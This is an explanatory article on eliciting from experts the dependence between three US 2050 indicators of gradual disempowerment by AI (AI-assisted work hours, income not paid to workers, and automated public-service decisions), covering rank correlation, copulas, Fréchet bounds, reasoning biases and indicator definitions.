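# Asking experts how AI's effects on society move together: eliciting dependence between indicators

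## Indicators, separate forecasts and joint forecasts

Expert elicitation is the practice of asking people who know a subject to state their uncertainty about it as probabilities, usually because the data that would settle the question do not exist. Much of the method comes from nuclear engineering. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study had to estimate the probability of accidents that had not yet happened at any plant, and it drew on expert opinion in a semi-formal way that many people distrusted at the time. Its results looked prescient after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the Commission's later studies introduced a traceable procedure for questioning experts. *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts* (Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles, 2018) recounts this history and adds that methods for asking how several quantities are related grew out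 of the methods for single quantities and have less research behind them.

Forecasts of AI's effects on society have mostly covered one quantity at a time. Organizers ask how widely AI will spread, then what share of national income will go to workers, then how much of government will run without officials. This approach is also common outside AI. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of methods for turning expert knowledge into probability distributions, lists a series of independent single-quantity questions as a popular strategy for problems with many unknowns. Separate questions work well enough when each answer is useful on its own, but less well when the worry is that several quantities will all go a certain way in the same future, as with gradual disempowerment.

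### Gradual disempowerment and three indicators

Gradual disempowerment is a scenario in which people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps rather than a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that these systems serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because the systems cannot run without human labor and thought. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply removes that need, and the deliberate steering weakens with it. For instance, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens represented. This can happen without any AI system plotting it, and the loss could become irreversible because the systems reinforce one another. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the process as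 local, often rational, delegations that accumulate and compound. Because the process has no single date, people try to track it through measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the decreases in human control may be too subtle to notice before people have ceded their authority, and suggests looking for them with something like time-series forecasting or longitudinal studies.

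An indicator is a measurable quantity with a fixed definition, place and date, such as the US labor share in 2050. Kulveit and colleagues propose a good many, among them AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and the role of AI in legal processes and policy. A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, gathers measures of this kind. Three are enough to work through every step of the method, all of them for the United States in 2050:

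- the share of work hours assisted by AI;
- the labor share of income, meaning the part of national income that workers receive as pay;
- the share of public-service decisions made without an official, such as a benefit claim that software settles with no civil servant involved.

The labor share matters to the scenario because most people steer the economy as consumers with money they earn from work. The share of decisions made without an official matters because, according to Kulveit and colleagues, human discretion inside the bureaucracy helps tie a state to the people it governs. The hours indicator is the weakest of the three as a sign of lost influence, because an assistant may make a worker more capable and leave them no less in charge. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between helpful augmentation and harmful displacement as an open research question. The hours indicator is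 still worth including because it should move early and because the other two plausibly depend on how far AI has spread.

Two of these indicators rise as human influence falls, while the labor share drops. The analyst therefore subtracts the labor share from 100% and uses the result, which is the share of income not paid to workers. A labor share of 52% becomes 48%. An increase in any of the three indicators is then adverse, where "adverse" means only "less human influence", whether people are better or worse off. A positive correlation between any two indicators now means that they tend to turn adverse together, and "all three are high" describes a future in which all three indicate less human influence.

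### Forecasts for one indicator and for several

A quantile is the value that an indicator falls below with a stated probability. Suppose an expert puts the 5% quantile of the labor share at 35%, the 50% quantile (the median) at 52% and the 95% quantile at 61%. She then sees a 5% chance that the labor share ends below 35%, a 50% chance that it ends below 52%, and a 5% chance that it ends above 61%. To get her quantiles for the share of income not paid to workers, an organizer subtracts each value from 100% and swaps the 5% and 95% labels. This gives a 5% quantile of 39%, a median of 48% and a 95% quantile of 65%. An organizer who forgets to swap the labels can easily spot the mistake, because the 5% quantile will be above the 95% quantile.

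Citing earlier research, *Expert-elicitation method for non-parametric joint priors using normalizing flows* (2024) recommends asking experts for quantiles rather than variances, which that research discourages in general, or means, which are a poor choice when a distribution is lopsided. The expert's forecast above is lopsided, with her 5% quantile 17 points below the median and her 95% quantile only 9 points above it. Forecasts for 2050 will often be lopsided too, since an expert may see a small chance of a very large change in one direction and little room for change in the other.

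A marginal forecast is a probability distribution for one indicator, given without reference to the others. It is built by drawing a smooth curve through a few quantiles. The name comes from the row and column totals written in the margins of a table. An expert's marginal forecast for the labor share averages over futures in which AI spreads everywhere and futures in which it stalls, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. She does not hold the other indicators fixed.

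A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of values that several indicators can take. For example, it gives the chance that more than 60% of income bypasses workers while software alone makes more than half of public-service decisions. Summing over the values of the other indicators gives each indicator's marginal forecast. Building the joint distribution from the marginal forecasts also requires knowing the dependence between the indicators.

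In *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017) define two quantities as independent, for a given expert, if learning the value of one would not change her beliefs about the other, and as dependent otherwise. Dependence is a weaker relation than cause and effect. For example, AI-assisted hours and automated public decisions could be strongly dependent even if neither influences the other, because both respond to a shared driver such as the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Learning that one came out high would then give the expert evidence about the driver, and so about the other.

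Under this definition, dependence is a property of an expert's beliefs, and two experts can reasonably disagree about it. Suppose two economists start with the same marginal forecast for the share of income not paid to workers in 2050, with a median of 48%. Organizers then tell them that AI will assist 85% of US work hours that year. One takes this as a sign that AI became very capable and raises her median to 56%. The other already thought assistance on that scale almost certain, and believes that pay depends mainly on labor law and taxes, so he keeps his median at 48%. Neither has made a mistake, and no data set could show otherwise, because 2050 will supply only one value for each indicator.

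An expert's answers can still be criticized if they are incoherent, meaning that no single probability distribution matches all of them. For example, no distribution matches the beliefs that hours and income almost always rise together, that income and automated decisions almost always rise together, and that hours and automated decisions almost always move in opposite directions.

### Rank correlation

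An analyst also needs to measure how strong the dependence is. Rank correlation measures how closely two indicators' rankings agree, on a scale from -1 to 1. The table below uses invented values to show five futures that an expert considers equally likely. The number in brackets is each value's rank within its column, counting from the lowest.

| Imagined future | Work hours assisted by AI | Income not paid to workers | Public-service decisions without an official |
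|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% (1) | 43% (2) | 6% (2) |
| B | 45% (2) | 41% (1) | 9% (3) |
| C | 55% (3) | 46% (3) | 3% (1) |
| D | 70% (4) | 60% (5) | 50% (5) |
| E | 85% (5) | 52% (4) | 20% (4) |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the ranks future by future. For hours and income the differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 4. With *n* futures and no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

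which here gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Both other pairs come to 0.6. Had the analyst left the labor share as it was, the 0.8 would have been -0.8. Kendall's rank correlation, the main alternative, goes through all ten pairs of futures and counts how often the two indicators put a pair in the same order. For hours and income they agree on eight pairs and disagree on two, so Kendall's figure is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The same beliefs give different numbers on the two scales, and anyone who reports one should name it.

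Ordinary correlation, also called Pearson's, uses the values themselves, and for hours and income in the table it is 0.75. Suppose the expert raises the share of income that bypasses workers in future D from 60% to 90%. D was already the highest in its column, so no rank changes and Spearman's correlation stays at 0.8, but Pearson's falls to 0.51. Her new view of how far income might move therefore appears in Pearson's correlation as a weaker link between income and AI-assisted hours.

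Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, explain that rank correlations, unlike Pearson's, do not depend on the marginal distributions, which is the general reason for preferring them. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010) treats linear correlation as the natural measure for quantities whose joint distribution is normal or has one of a few related shapes. Shares that are confined to the range 0 to 100% and have lopsided forecasts are unlikely to follow such a distribution.

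Rank correlation measures whether two indicators tend to rise together or move in opposite directions. Clemen and Reilly point out that it cannot represent a U-shaped or hump-shaped relation. For example, an expert might believe that AI raises the labor share while it assists up to half of work hours, but lowers that share beyond this point as it starts to replace people. This expert would see the two indicators as strongly dependent, even though their rank correlation could be close to zero. It is worth asking experts about such beliefs before asking them for a number.

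### Splitting a joint distribution in two

In 1959 the mathematician Abe Sklar published the theorem that any joint distribution splits into the marginal forecasts and a copula, which describes dependence. An organizer can therefore ask about marginal forecasts and dependence separately.

To see what a copula contains, replace every value of an indicator by its percentile in the expert's own marginal forecast. For the expert above, 48% of income not paid to workers becomes 0.50, and 65% becomes 0.95. Once she has done this for every indicator, they all run evenly from 0 to 1, and nothing remains of her views on how high any of them will go. What does remain is how the percentiles go together. Clemen and Reilly write the theorem as

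*F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *C*(*F*₁(*x*₁), …, *F*ₙ(*x*ₙ)).

The *F* on the left is the probability that every indicator ends at or below its stated value, each *F*ᵢ turns a value into a percentile, and *C* is the copula. When the indicators vary continuously, as shares roughly do, each joint distribution has only one copula.

For two indicators, *C*(0.5, 0.5) is the probability an expert gives to both ending below her medians. It is 0.25 if she considers the indicators independent, 0.5 if she thinks they move in lockstep, and 0 if she thinks they move in exact opposition. These values do not depend on what her medians are.

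Elicitation relies on the reverse of this split, in which any set of marginal forecasts can be combined with any copula to give a valid joint distribution. The two parts can therefore come from different sources. In their 2018 chapter, Werner and colleagues let the analyst take the marginals from historical data, where available, or elicit them in a separate session. A rank correlation, however, only summarizes a copula. Werner and colleagues stress in their 2017 review that copulas with the same rank correlation can behave very differently, especially at the extremes.

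### The order of work

The work has five steps: define, ask, fit, combine, and check. Experts supply the judgments, a facilitator runs the session, and an analyst prepares the session and finishes the results. One person may be both facilitator and analyst. Organizers choose experts for their knowledge of the subject, so they cannot assume that an economist or a former civil servant is comfortable with probabilities. Experts therefore receive training in the exact form of question before they give answers that count toward the results.

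The first step is to choose the indicators and decide which links between them to ask about. Experts then give a marginal forecast for each indicator, because they need a median before they can judge whether the indicator will land above it. Next, they answer questions about dependence and give their reasons, which are recorded with the numbers. These questions need careful wording because the 2017 review found that evidence on how wording affects the answers is scarce and often conflicting, much more so than for questions about single quantities.

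Fitting turns one expert's answers into one joint distribution. If the analyst assumes a normal copula, the three indicators need only three marginal forecasts and three correlations, one for each pair. Combining merges the distributions of several experts, who may disagree for good reasons, as the two economists did. Checking means showing experts what their answers imply, preferably in pictures, and testing how much the result changes when an answer changes slightly. An expert who sees that her answers imply a one-in-three chance of a future she considers far-fetched will usually want to revise one of them, and the schedule should leave time for that.

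## What separate forecasts leave out

Suppose an expert has given only a marginal forecast for each of the three indicators. For each indicator, the organizers pick an adverse threshold that she thinks has a 10% chance of being crossed: AI assists more than 90% of work hours, more than 60% of income bypasses workers, and software alone makes more than half of public-service decisions. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment wants to know the chance that all three happen. The expert's forecasts are compatible with any answer from 0 to 10%.

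| How the indicators go together | All three pass | At least one passes | Both others pass, given that one has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never two at once | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Independent | 0.1% | 27% | 1% |
| Normal copula, correlations of 0.5 | 1.6% | 22% | 16% |
| Normal copula, correlations of 0.8 | 4.1% | 17% | 41% |
| Lockstep | 10% | 10% | 100% |

Under independence, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. For the normal copula, the analyst treats each indicator as a normal variable with a shared part and a part of its own:

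*Z*ᵢ = √ρ *M* + √(1 − ρ) *E*ᵢ.

One can think of *M* as the pace of AI progress, while ρ is the correlation between each pair. An indicator passes its threshold when *Z*ᵢ is above 1.28, which happens 10% of the time. With ρ at 0.5 and average AI progress, each indicator has a 3.5% chance of passing, and all three pass about once in 23,000 cases. If progress is two standard deviations faster than average, each has a 57% chance and all three have a 19% chance. Averaging over every pace of progress gives 1.6%. (These correlations are on the normal scale. Spearman's would be 0.48 and 0.79.)

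Stronger dependence raises the chance that all three thresholds are passed and lowers the chance that at least one is. The expected number passed is 0.3 in every row, but with stronger dependence those passes are concentrated in fewer futures. For rarer events, the chance of passing all three differs between rows by a larger factor. If each threshold had a 1% chance of being passed, the chance of passing all three would be one in a million under independence and 1% in lockstep.

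### The highest and lowest possible chance

The limits of 0 and 10% are examples of the Fréchet bounds. The upper bound is the probability of the least likely indicator, the labor share, because any future in which all three indicators pass is also one in which the labor share passes.

For the lower bound, consider how the joint event can fail to happen. At least one indicator has to miss its threshold, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the separate chances of missing, because the sum counts a future with two misses twice. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) uses this argument to prove the bound for any number of variables. If indicator *i* passes with probability *p*ᵢ, then

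max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ P(all *n* pass) ≤ min(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ).

If three events each have a 10% chance, the sum on the left is 0.3 − 2, which is negative, so the lower bound is zero. If each has a 90% chance, the bounds are 70% and 90%. We can therefore learn a good deal from separate forecasts about whether several likely events will all happen, but very little about whether several unlikely ones will.

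*Joint Exclusivity* (Mohammed, 2026) gives a simple construction that reaches the bound of zero. Each indicator has an arc as long as its probability, and the arcs are laid end to end around a circle with a circumference of 1. An indicator passes if a spun pointer lands in its arc. Three arcs of 0.1 never overlap, so no two indicators pass together. Longer arcs may overlap, but Mohammed shows that the chance of all *n* indicators passing can still be zero whenever their probabilities add up to no more than *n* − 1. For three indicators, that allows an average probability of up to two thirds.

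One of Mohammed's examples shows that asking only about pairs can miss how three quantities behave together. Three insurance policies each cover a different eight months of the year against a disaster that strikes once, on a random date. Any two policies share four months, but no date falls under all three. If the size of the loss is the same for every policy and varies enough from year to year, the payouts of any two policies are positively correlated, even though no disaster triggers all three.

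The same can happen with the AI indicators. Under the normal copula with correlations of 0.5, each pair of indicators has a 3.2% chance of passing together. An analyst who knows only the marginal forecasts and those pair probabilities can still put the chance of all three passing anywhere from 0 to 3.2%. The figure of 1.6% comes from choosing a normal copula. Knowing the pair probabilities still cuts the upper limit from 10% to 3.2%. *Marginal and dependence uncertainty* (2017) argues generally for collecting such partial information, since bounds based on marginals alone are often too wide to be useful. In finance, for example, they may restrict the price of an option on several assets no more than the basic rule against riskless profit does.

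### Scenarios made of medians

Organizers who have collected separate forecasts often want to present one central future, and the obvious way is to take the median of each indicator. The five imagined futures used earlier to compute rank correlations have medians of 55% for AI-assisted hours, 46% for income not paid to workers and 9% for public-service decisions made without an official. None of the five has all three values. Future C has the first two, but software makes only 3% of its public-service decisions.

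More detailed separate forecasts don't remove the problem. An indicator here counts as ending "near its median" if it lands in the middle fifth of its marginal forecast. If three indicators are independent, the probability that all of them end near their medians is 0.8%. If they move in lockstep, it is 20%. Other kinds of dependence can make it zero, for instance if the expert expects AI either to stall or to transform everything and each indicator's median falls between those two outcomes.

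A "high AI" scenario that sets every indicator at its 90% quantile has the same weakness. The chance that all the indicators turn out at least that extreme depends on how they move together, so it isn't necessarily the 10% that the label suggests. The table above gives the chance for each kind of dependence, but the marginal forecasts don't show which row applies.

### Multiplying the numbers and believing the story

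A reader who sees three chances of 10% and wonders how likely all three are together will often multiply them. This assumes the indicators are independent, though the reader has probably never considered whether they are related. Analysts very commonly assume independence too and rarely scrutinize the assumption, according to Iskandar (2026) in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*. Iskandar analyzed a decision about how many animals to test before letting an imported herd pass inspection, using eleven sets of assumptions about how the infection rate, the cost of an outbreak and the accuracy of the test were related. The choice of assumptions materially changed the estimated chance of a large loss, and the analyses that ignored or simplified dependence made the range of plausible outcomes look narrower.

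Correlation neglect is psychologists' and economists' term for treating related things as if they were independent. In *Correlation Neglect in Financial Decision-Making* (2011), Erik Eyster and Georg Weizsäcker gave people pairs of investment problems that offered the same attainable returns and differed only in the correlation between the assets. A careful investor would have ended up with the same returns in both. The participants often didn't, because many treated correlated assets as unrelated or put half their money in each. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann found a similar error in how people handle evidence. Many of their participants averaged reports that partly repeated one source as if each were new information, though others corrected for the overlap. Neither study involved AI forecasts, but readers of separate forecasts are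 worse placed than the investors because they lack the information needed to work out the correlation, which the investors had.

People make the opposite mistake when the events form a good story. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported a test with professional forecasters at a 1982 congress. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the typical answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations, and the typical answer was 0.47%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because every future with both events includes the suspension. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman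 called this error the conjunction fallacy.

Gradual disempowerment is a story of this kind. AI takes over work, wages shrink, the state no longer depends on its taxpayers, and software replaces officials. Each step seems to explain the next. An expert who gave each of the three thresholds a 10% chance might, having just read this story, put the chance of all three at 12%. That must be a mistake, because the chance of all three can't exceed the chance of any one of them (the upper Fréchet bound). An answer of 8% is within the bound but could still be too high. She may have been carried away by the story, or she may have good grounds for thinking that the indicators move almost in lockstep, and the organizers can only tell by asking for her reasons.

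### How economy, culture and state could reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues offer reasons for expecting strong dependence. They describe how each of three systems, the economy, culture and the state, influences the other two:

- Economy to culture: companies advertise, sponsor events and buy media outlets, and most of the largest social media sites already belong to firms that have invested heavily in frontier AI.
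- Economy to state: firms lobby and donate to campaigns. Even without this, politicians favor the industries that keep their constituents prosperous.
- State to economy: governments set taxes and property rights, and decide which contracts the courts will enforce.
- State to culture: governments shape school curricula, fund some cultural activities and outlaw some forms of expression.
- Culture to state: public opinion affects votes, and under less democratic governments a cultural shift can lead to reform or revolution.
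- Culture to economy: values affect what people buy and which careers they choose. A new stigma could leave an industry unable to hire.

Four of these six pathways begin or end in culture, a shared driver that none of the three indicators measures. For example, all three indicators would probably rise if people became more comfortable leaving decisions to AI.

The pathways are reasons to doubt independence, but they do not establish the direction of the dependence. A state can use its power over the economy to speed up automation or to tax it. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that influence between systems does not inherently favor human values. The tobacco industry, for instance, used its money for decades to shape both policy and public attitudes. Their case for expecting the systems to get worse together depends on two further arguments.

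Similar incentives act on every system at once, which gives the indicators another shared driver. AI companies gain from lighter regulation, states compete with each other over AI, and some people want less stigma around close relationships with AI systems. Repairing one system can also put more strain on the next. If the state makes up for lost wages with payments funded by AI profits, people keep an income but now depend on the state, which weakens their political position. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) cites a formal model with a related link, in which automation and political repression are complements, so more of one makes the other more worthwhile.

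Kulveit and colleagues argue that misalignment in one system may raise the chance of misalignment in others, which is a claim about conditional probabilities. If they are right, the chance that software makes most public-service decisions should be above 10% in futures where most income bypasses workers. But their argument is as consistent with 15% as with 80%, and these imply very different chances for the full scenario. If the feedback starts only after people have lost a lot of influence, the dependence would also be strongest in the worst futures. This is a reason to consider copulas that make joint extremes more likely than the normal copula does.

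Reinforcement can also work in people's favor. Voters with good wages can fund campaigns and defend public services, and a responsive state can protect their wages. Someone who expects the systems to support each other in this way should also give the indicators a positive correlation, and will probably differ from Kulveit and colleagues mainly in the marginal forecasts. If each of three indicators has a 10% chance of passing its threshold, the chance that all three do rises from 0.1% under independence to 10% under perfect correlation, but the chance that none does also rises, from 73% to 90%.

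### Critics who expect pushback

Several critics expect people to respond before the process gets far. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include only feedback that reinforces the risk, and leave out political mobilization, conflict and the differences between countries. He cites as precedents the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, the farm workers who later destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots, and the Hollywood writers who recently went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. He adds that the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than earlier groups. His precedents are better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed, since he acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived.

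Other sources focus on ordinary politics. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* expects public anger to bring demands for oversight. *How to Count AIs* (2026) responds to the worry about gradual disempowerment by saying that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how 33 parliaments approach AI and work, distinguishes responses that help workers adapt, such as retraining, from rules on the pace and terms of deployment. Retraining might protect wages while AI-assisted hours keep rising, which would weaken the link between those two indicators. Limits on deployment could hold down both wages and AI-assisted hours.

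An expert who says "politics will push back" has not specified how the indicators depend on each other. Suppose that falling wages lead Congress to require a human official for every benefit decision. The fall in wages then makes the public-service indicator less likely to pass, and its correlation with the income indicator could turn negative. Suppose instead that a general backlash either succeeds and holds all three indicators down, or fails and lets all three rise. Uncertainty about this shared driver then makes the dependence stronger. Or the public might tolerate any two of the changes but revolt before the third. Every pair could then be positively related even though the full scenario never happens, as with the three insurance policies. Jedlička's account allows for all of these possibilities, because he also imagines a bloc of workers and firms that depend on AI and defend its expansion.

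Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the critics are relying on one of the systems in question. Elections could continue while AI systems do most of the drafting and applying of laws, and a state with AI-run surveillance might be able to stop protests before they grow. The disagreement is partly about whether voters can still influence the state once it needs neither their taxes nor their labor. An organizer can raise this with experts by asking how their forecast for public-service decisions would change if they learned that most income did not go to workers.

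*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a long critique of the paper, argues that even if wages disappear, some humans will still own capital, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. The critique predicts extreme concentration of power among a few people. Its rough guess is that the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than either this or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, if developers can make AI do what people want. It also argues that a gradual process leaves time to understand the problem and respond. The point about capital mainly affects how to interpret the income indicator, since people could still have plenty of income from other sources if the labor share were 30%. It has less bearing on whether the indicators move together. In a reply on the same page, one of the paper's authors notes that property rights and taxes both depend on the state to enforce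 them. If so, people who live on capital or transfers have more to lose when the state stops serving them, which links the economic and political risks more closely.

An expert's answer for one country may not apply to another. Jedlička suggests that the European Union may be better placed to absorb job losses, while China's government has tighter control over deployment. A correlation given for the United States should therefore not be reused for either without asking the expert again.

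### When dependence can be ignored

Some questions need only the marginal forecasts. The mean of a sum is always the sum of the means, so an analyst can ignore dependence when calculating the expected value of an index that averages the three indicators. The same is true of the expected number of thresholds passed, which Mohammed notes is the sum of the separate probabilities (here 0.3) for any joint distribution.

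Separate forecasts do not determine the spread or median of a sum, or the mean of a product. For example, the variance of the number of thresholds passed is 0.27 if the indicators are independent and 0.81 if they move in lockstep. Separate forecasts are also not enough to work out the expected harm if harms compound. If passing all three thresholds is much more than three times as bad as passing one, as Kulveit and colleagues believe, the expected harm depends heavily on how often the thresholds are passed together.

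Dependence also doesn't matter for a decision based on a single indicator. A pension agency funded by a payroll tax may only need to know how likely the labor share is to fall below 40%, which the marginal forecast provides. But if the agency could wait and revise its plans, it would need the dependence, because AI-assisted hours should change before the labor share does and could be an early sign of a fall.

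## Defining the indicators and choosing which links to ask about

Two experts asked about "AI adoption" can forecast different things. In spring 2026, 45% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which draws on the same survey, reports that 39.2% of workers had used it in the past week and that it assisted 6.3% of work hours. If one expert has the first measure in mind and another has the last, there is no point in comparing their forecasts for 2050 or asking either of them how adoption moves with wages. Organizers therefore have to specify each indicator's source, country, unit and date before they ask any questions.

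| Indicator (United States, calendar year 2050) | Definition | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by AI | Share of all hours worked by employed adults aged 18 to 64 in which they used generative AI or its successors, averaged over the year's surveys | 5.3% (August 2026) |
| Income not paid to workers | 100% minus the labor share of nonfarm business output, averaged over four quarters | 47.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
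| Public-service decisions without an official | Share of first decisions on claims for unemployment insurance, food assistance and Medicaid that take effect before any official has looked at the case | No official figure |

The hours figure comes from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which reports a series of national online surveys. Respondents recall how often they used AI and roughly how long they spent on it each day, in bands such as 15 to 59 minutes. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* describes how researchers combine these answers with hours worked to put bounds on the share. The result is noisy. It fell from 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026 to 5.3% in August, and it seems doubtful that Americans really cut back by a sixth so quickly. An average over the year's surveys is a safer target than any single survey.

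The labor share has a longer record. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.9% of output for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Bureau revised this to 52.8% in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The series covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of GDP. Nobody can observe how much of a self-employed person's income is pay for work, so the Bureau assumes that the self-employed earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector.

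Commerce Department data give a different number, with pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). The expert whose median for 2050 was 52% expects almost no change if she means the Bureau's series, but expects workers' share to rise if she means this one. Because agencies also revise their figures, organizers should say which edition counts (for instance, the one current at the end of 2051) and what will replace the series if it ends before then.

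No good measure exists for the third indicator. Federal agencies publish inventories of their AI systems, but these count systems rather than decisions and leave out the states, which handle most benefit claims. The federal government also reports how many Medicaid renewals states complete from data they already hold, though a caseworker may have handled some of them. If a broad definition counted each accepted income-tax return as a decision, the indicator might already be high, because software has long processed most returns without an official reading them. The narrow definition in the table avoids this problem, and an auditor could measure the indicator by tracing a random sample of claims.

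It still has gaps. A caseworker who approves whatever the software recommends counts as an official, even if she has no real influence. Experts also need to know current federal law, which requires state civil-service staff to certify households for food assistance. Organizers should ask each expert for today's value as well as the value in 2050. Two experts may disagree about 2050 only because one believes software already makes 30% of these decisions and the other believes it makes 2%.

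### Over time and across futures

AI use and the share of income that bypasses workers can "move together" in two senses: both can rise over the same years of a single history, or the possible futures for 2050 with unusually high AI use can also tend to have an unusually large share of income bypassing workers. A joint distribution for 2050 describes the second relation, but the charts experts have seen show the first.

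Two unrelated series can be strongly correlated because both trend over time, as the statistician Udny Yule explained in *Why Do We Sometimes Get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926). From 1866 to 1911, the share of English and Welsh marriages that took place in the Church of England had a correlation of 0.95 with the death rate. Both were falling, for unrelated reasons. Series without a steady trend can mislead in the same way. In 1974, Clive Granger and Paul Newbold simulated pairs of unrelated series, each wandering at random from its last value, and they found a significant relation in about three quarters of cases using a standard test.

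It is easy to make the same mistake with the labor share. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that it fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, but has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. Most of the decline therefore came before generative AI existed. Anything that grew steadily over those decades, including computing power, will correlate strongly with the labor share.

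A small model shows how far apart the two relations can be. Suppose AI-assisted hours rise by *a* = 2 points a year from 2026 to 2050 and the share of income not paid to workers rises by *b* = 0.5 points. Each fluctuates around its trend, with standard deviations of *s* = 5 and *u* = 2 points, and the fluctuations are unrelated. The correlation between the two levels over these 25 years is then about

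*abV* / √((*a*²*V* + *s*²)(*b*²*V* + *u*²)) = 52 / √(233 × 17) = 0.83,

where *V* = 52 is the variance of the numbers 1 to 25. Yet if an expert is sure of both trends, learning that hours ended 5 points above trend in 2050 tells her nothing about income. Across her futures the correlation is zero.

Now suppose she is unsure of the trends. She thinks hours will rise by either 1 or 3 points a year, and the share of income not paid to workers by either 0.2 or 0.8 points, with the two values for each indicator equally likely.

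| What she believes about the trends | Correlation across futures in 2050 |
|---|---|
| The two trends are unrelated | 0 |
| Fast growth in one comes with fast growth in the other | 0.94 |
| Fast growth in one comes with slow growth in the other | -0.94 |

The last row could describe someone who expects rapid adoption to provoke laws that protect pay. Both indicators still rise in every future she imagines, so a chart of any one of them would show a positive correlation. The historical chart would look much the same to her as to someone in the row above, so it can't show which of them is right.

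Organizers should therefore ask each expert something like this: "In the versions of 2050 that you consider possible and where AI assists more work hours than your median, is the share of income not paid to workers usually above your median too? It doesn't matter that both may rise between now and then." If organizers show historical data, year-to-year changes or departures from trend are less misleading than levels. Even so, the *GenAI Adoption Tracker* rests on only nine surveys, and a short-run relation between quarterly changes may have little to do with where the indicators stand after 24 years.

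### Lags and overlapping definitions

Asking about both indicators in the same year can hide a strong link. Suppose AI assists about 85% of work hours by 2050 in every future an expert considers, but reaches that level by 2035 in half of them and only by 2048 in the rest. If wages take ten years to respond, the labor share in 2050 will be much lower in the early futures. The hours figure for 2050 is nearly the same in every future, so it is almost no help in predicting the labor share, whereas the figure for 2040 would distinguish the two groups.

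Some delay between indicators is likely. The St. Louis Fed found that workers who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, which suggests that people take time to learn what it is good for. Firms and legislatures may take longer. Organizers can allow for a delay by pairing hours in 2040 with the labor share in 2050, provided they have a reason for the gap they choose. Asking about every indicator at both dates is more thorough but requires many more questions, because three indicators at two dates make six quantities and 15 pairs.

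Other links come from the indicators' definitions. Bick, Blandin and Deming state in their notes to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that time saved through AI is set to zero for people who don't use it. An exercise that included both time saved and hours assisted would find them related whatever experts believed about the economy.

The choice of labor share measure also matters. The Commerce Department's measure is based on gross domestic income, which includes government employees' pay, so replacing caseworkers with software would lower the measure through accounting alone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics excludes general government from its business figures, which is a good reason to prefer them in this exercise.

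A less obvious overlap affects the hours indicator, which Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* defines as a share of the hours that employed people work. If AI assists 40 of every 100 hours and then takes over 20 of those 40, people work 80 hours, 20 of them with AI. The indicator falls from 40% to 25% while workers lose pay. An expert who expects wholesale replacement could therefore give hours and income a negative correlation for a reason unrelated to AI being held back. Organizers can explain this to experts or add the lost hours back, counting work that AI does alone as assisted.

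Links of this kind are real dependence and belong in the joint distribution, but they are not evidence that the economy and the state reinforce each other's drift away from human influence. An analyst can often calculate these links, which is better than asking experts to guess them.

### Three routes to the same dependence

Once organizers have fixed the indicators, they must decide where the information about dependence will come from. Werner and colleagues, in their 2017 review, distinguish three routes, using the example of a project whose activities have uncertain costs. A manager can directly judge how the costs vary together. She can include an outside factor that affects several activities and derive the dependence from it. Or she can judge the total cost separately and work backwards to a pattern of dependence that would produce it.

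The most common method in the literature is to ask experts directly about each pair of indicators, which means three pairs for the AI indicators. This method needs few assumptions, but in each answer experts have to account for everything that might connect the pair, from better models to a change in labor law.

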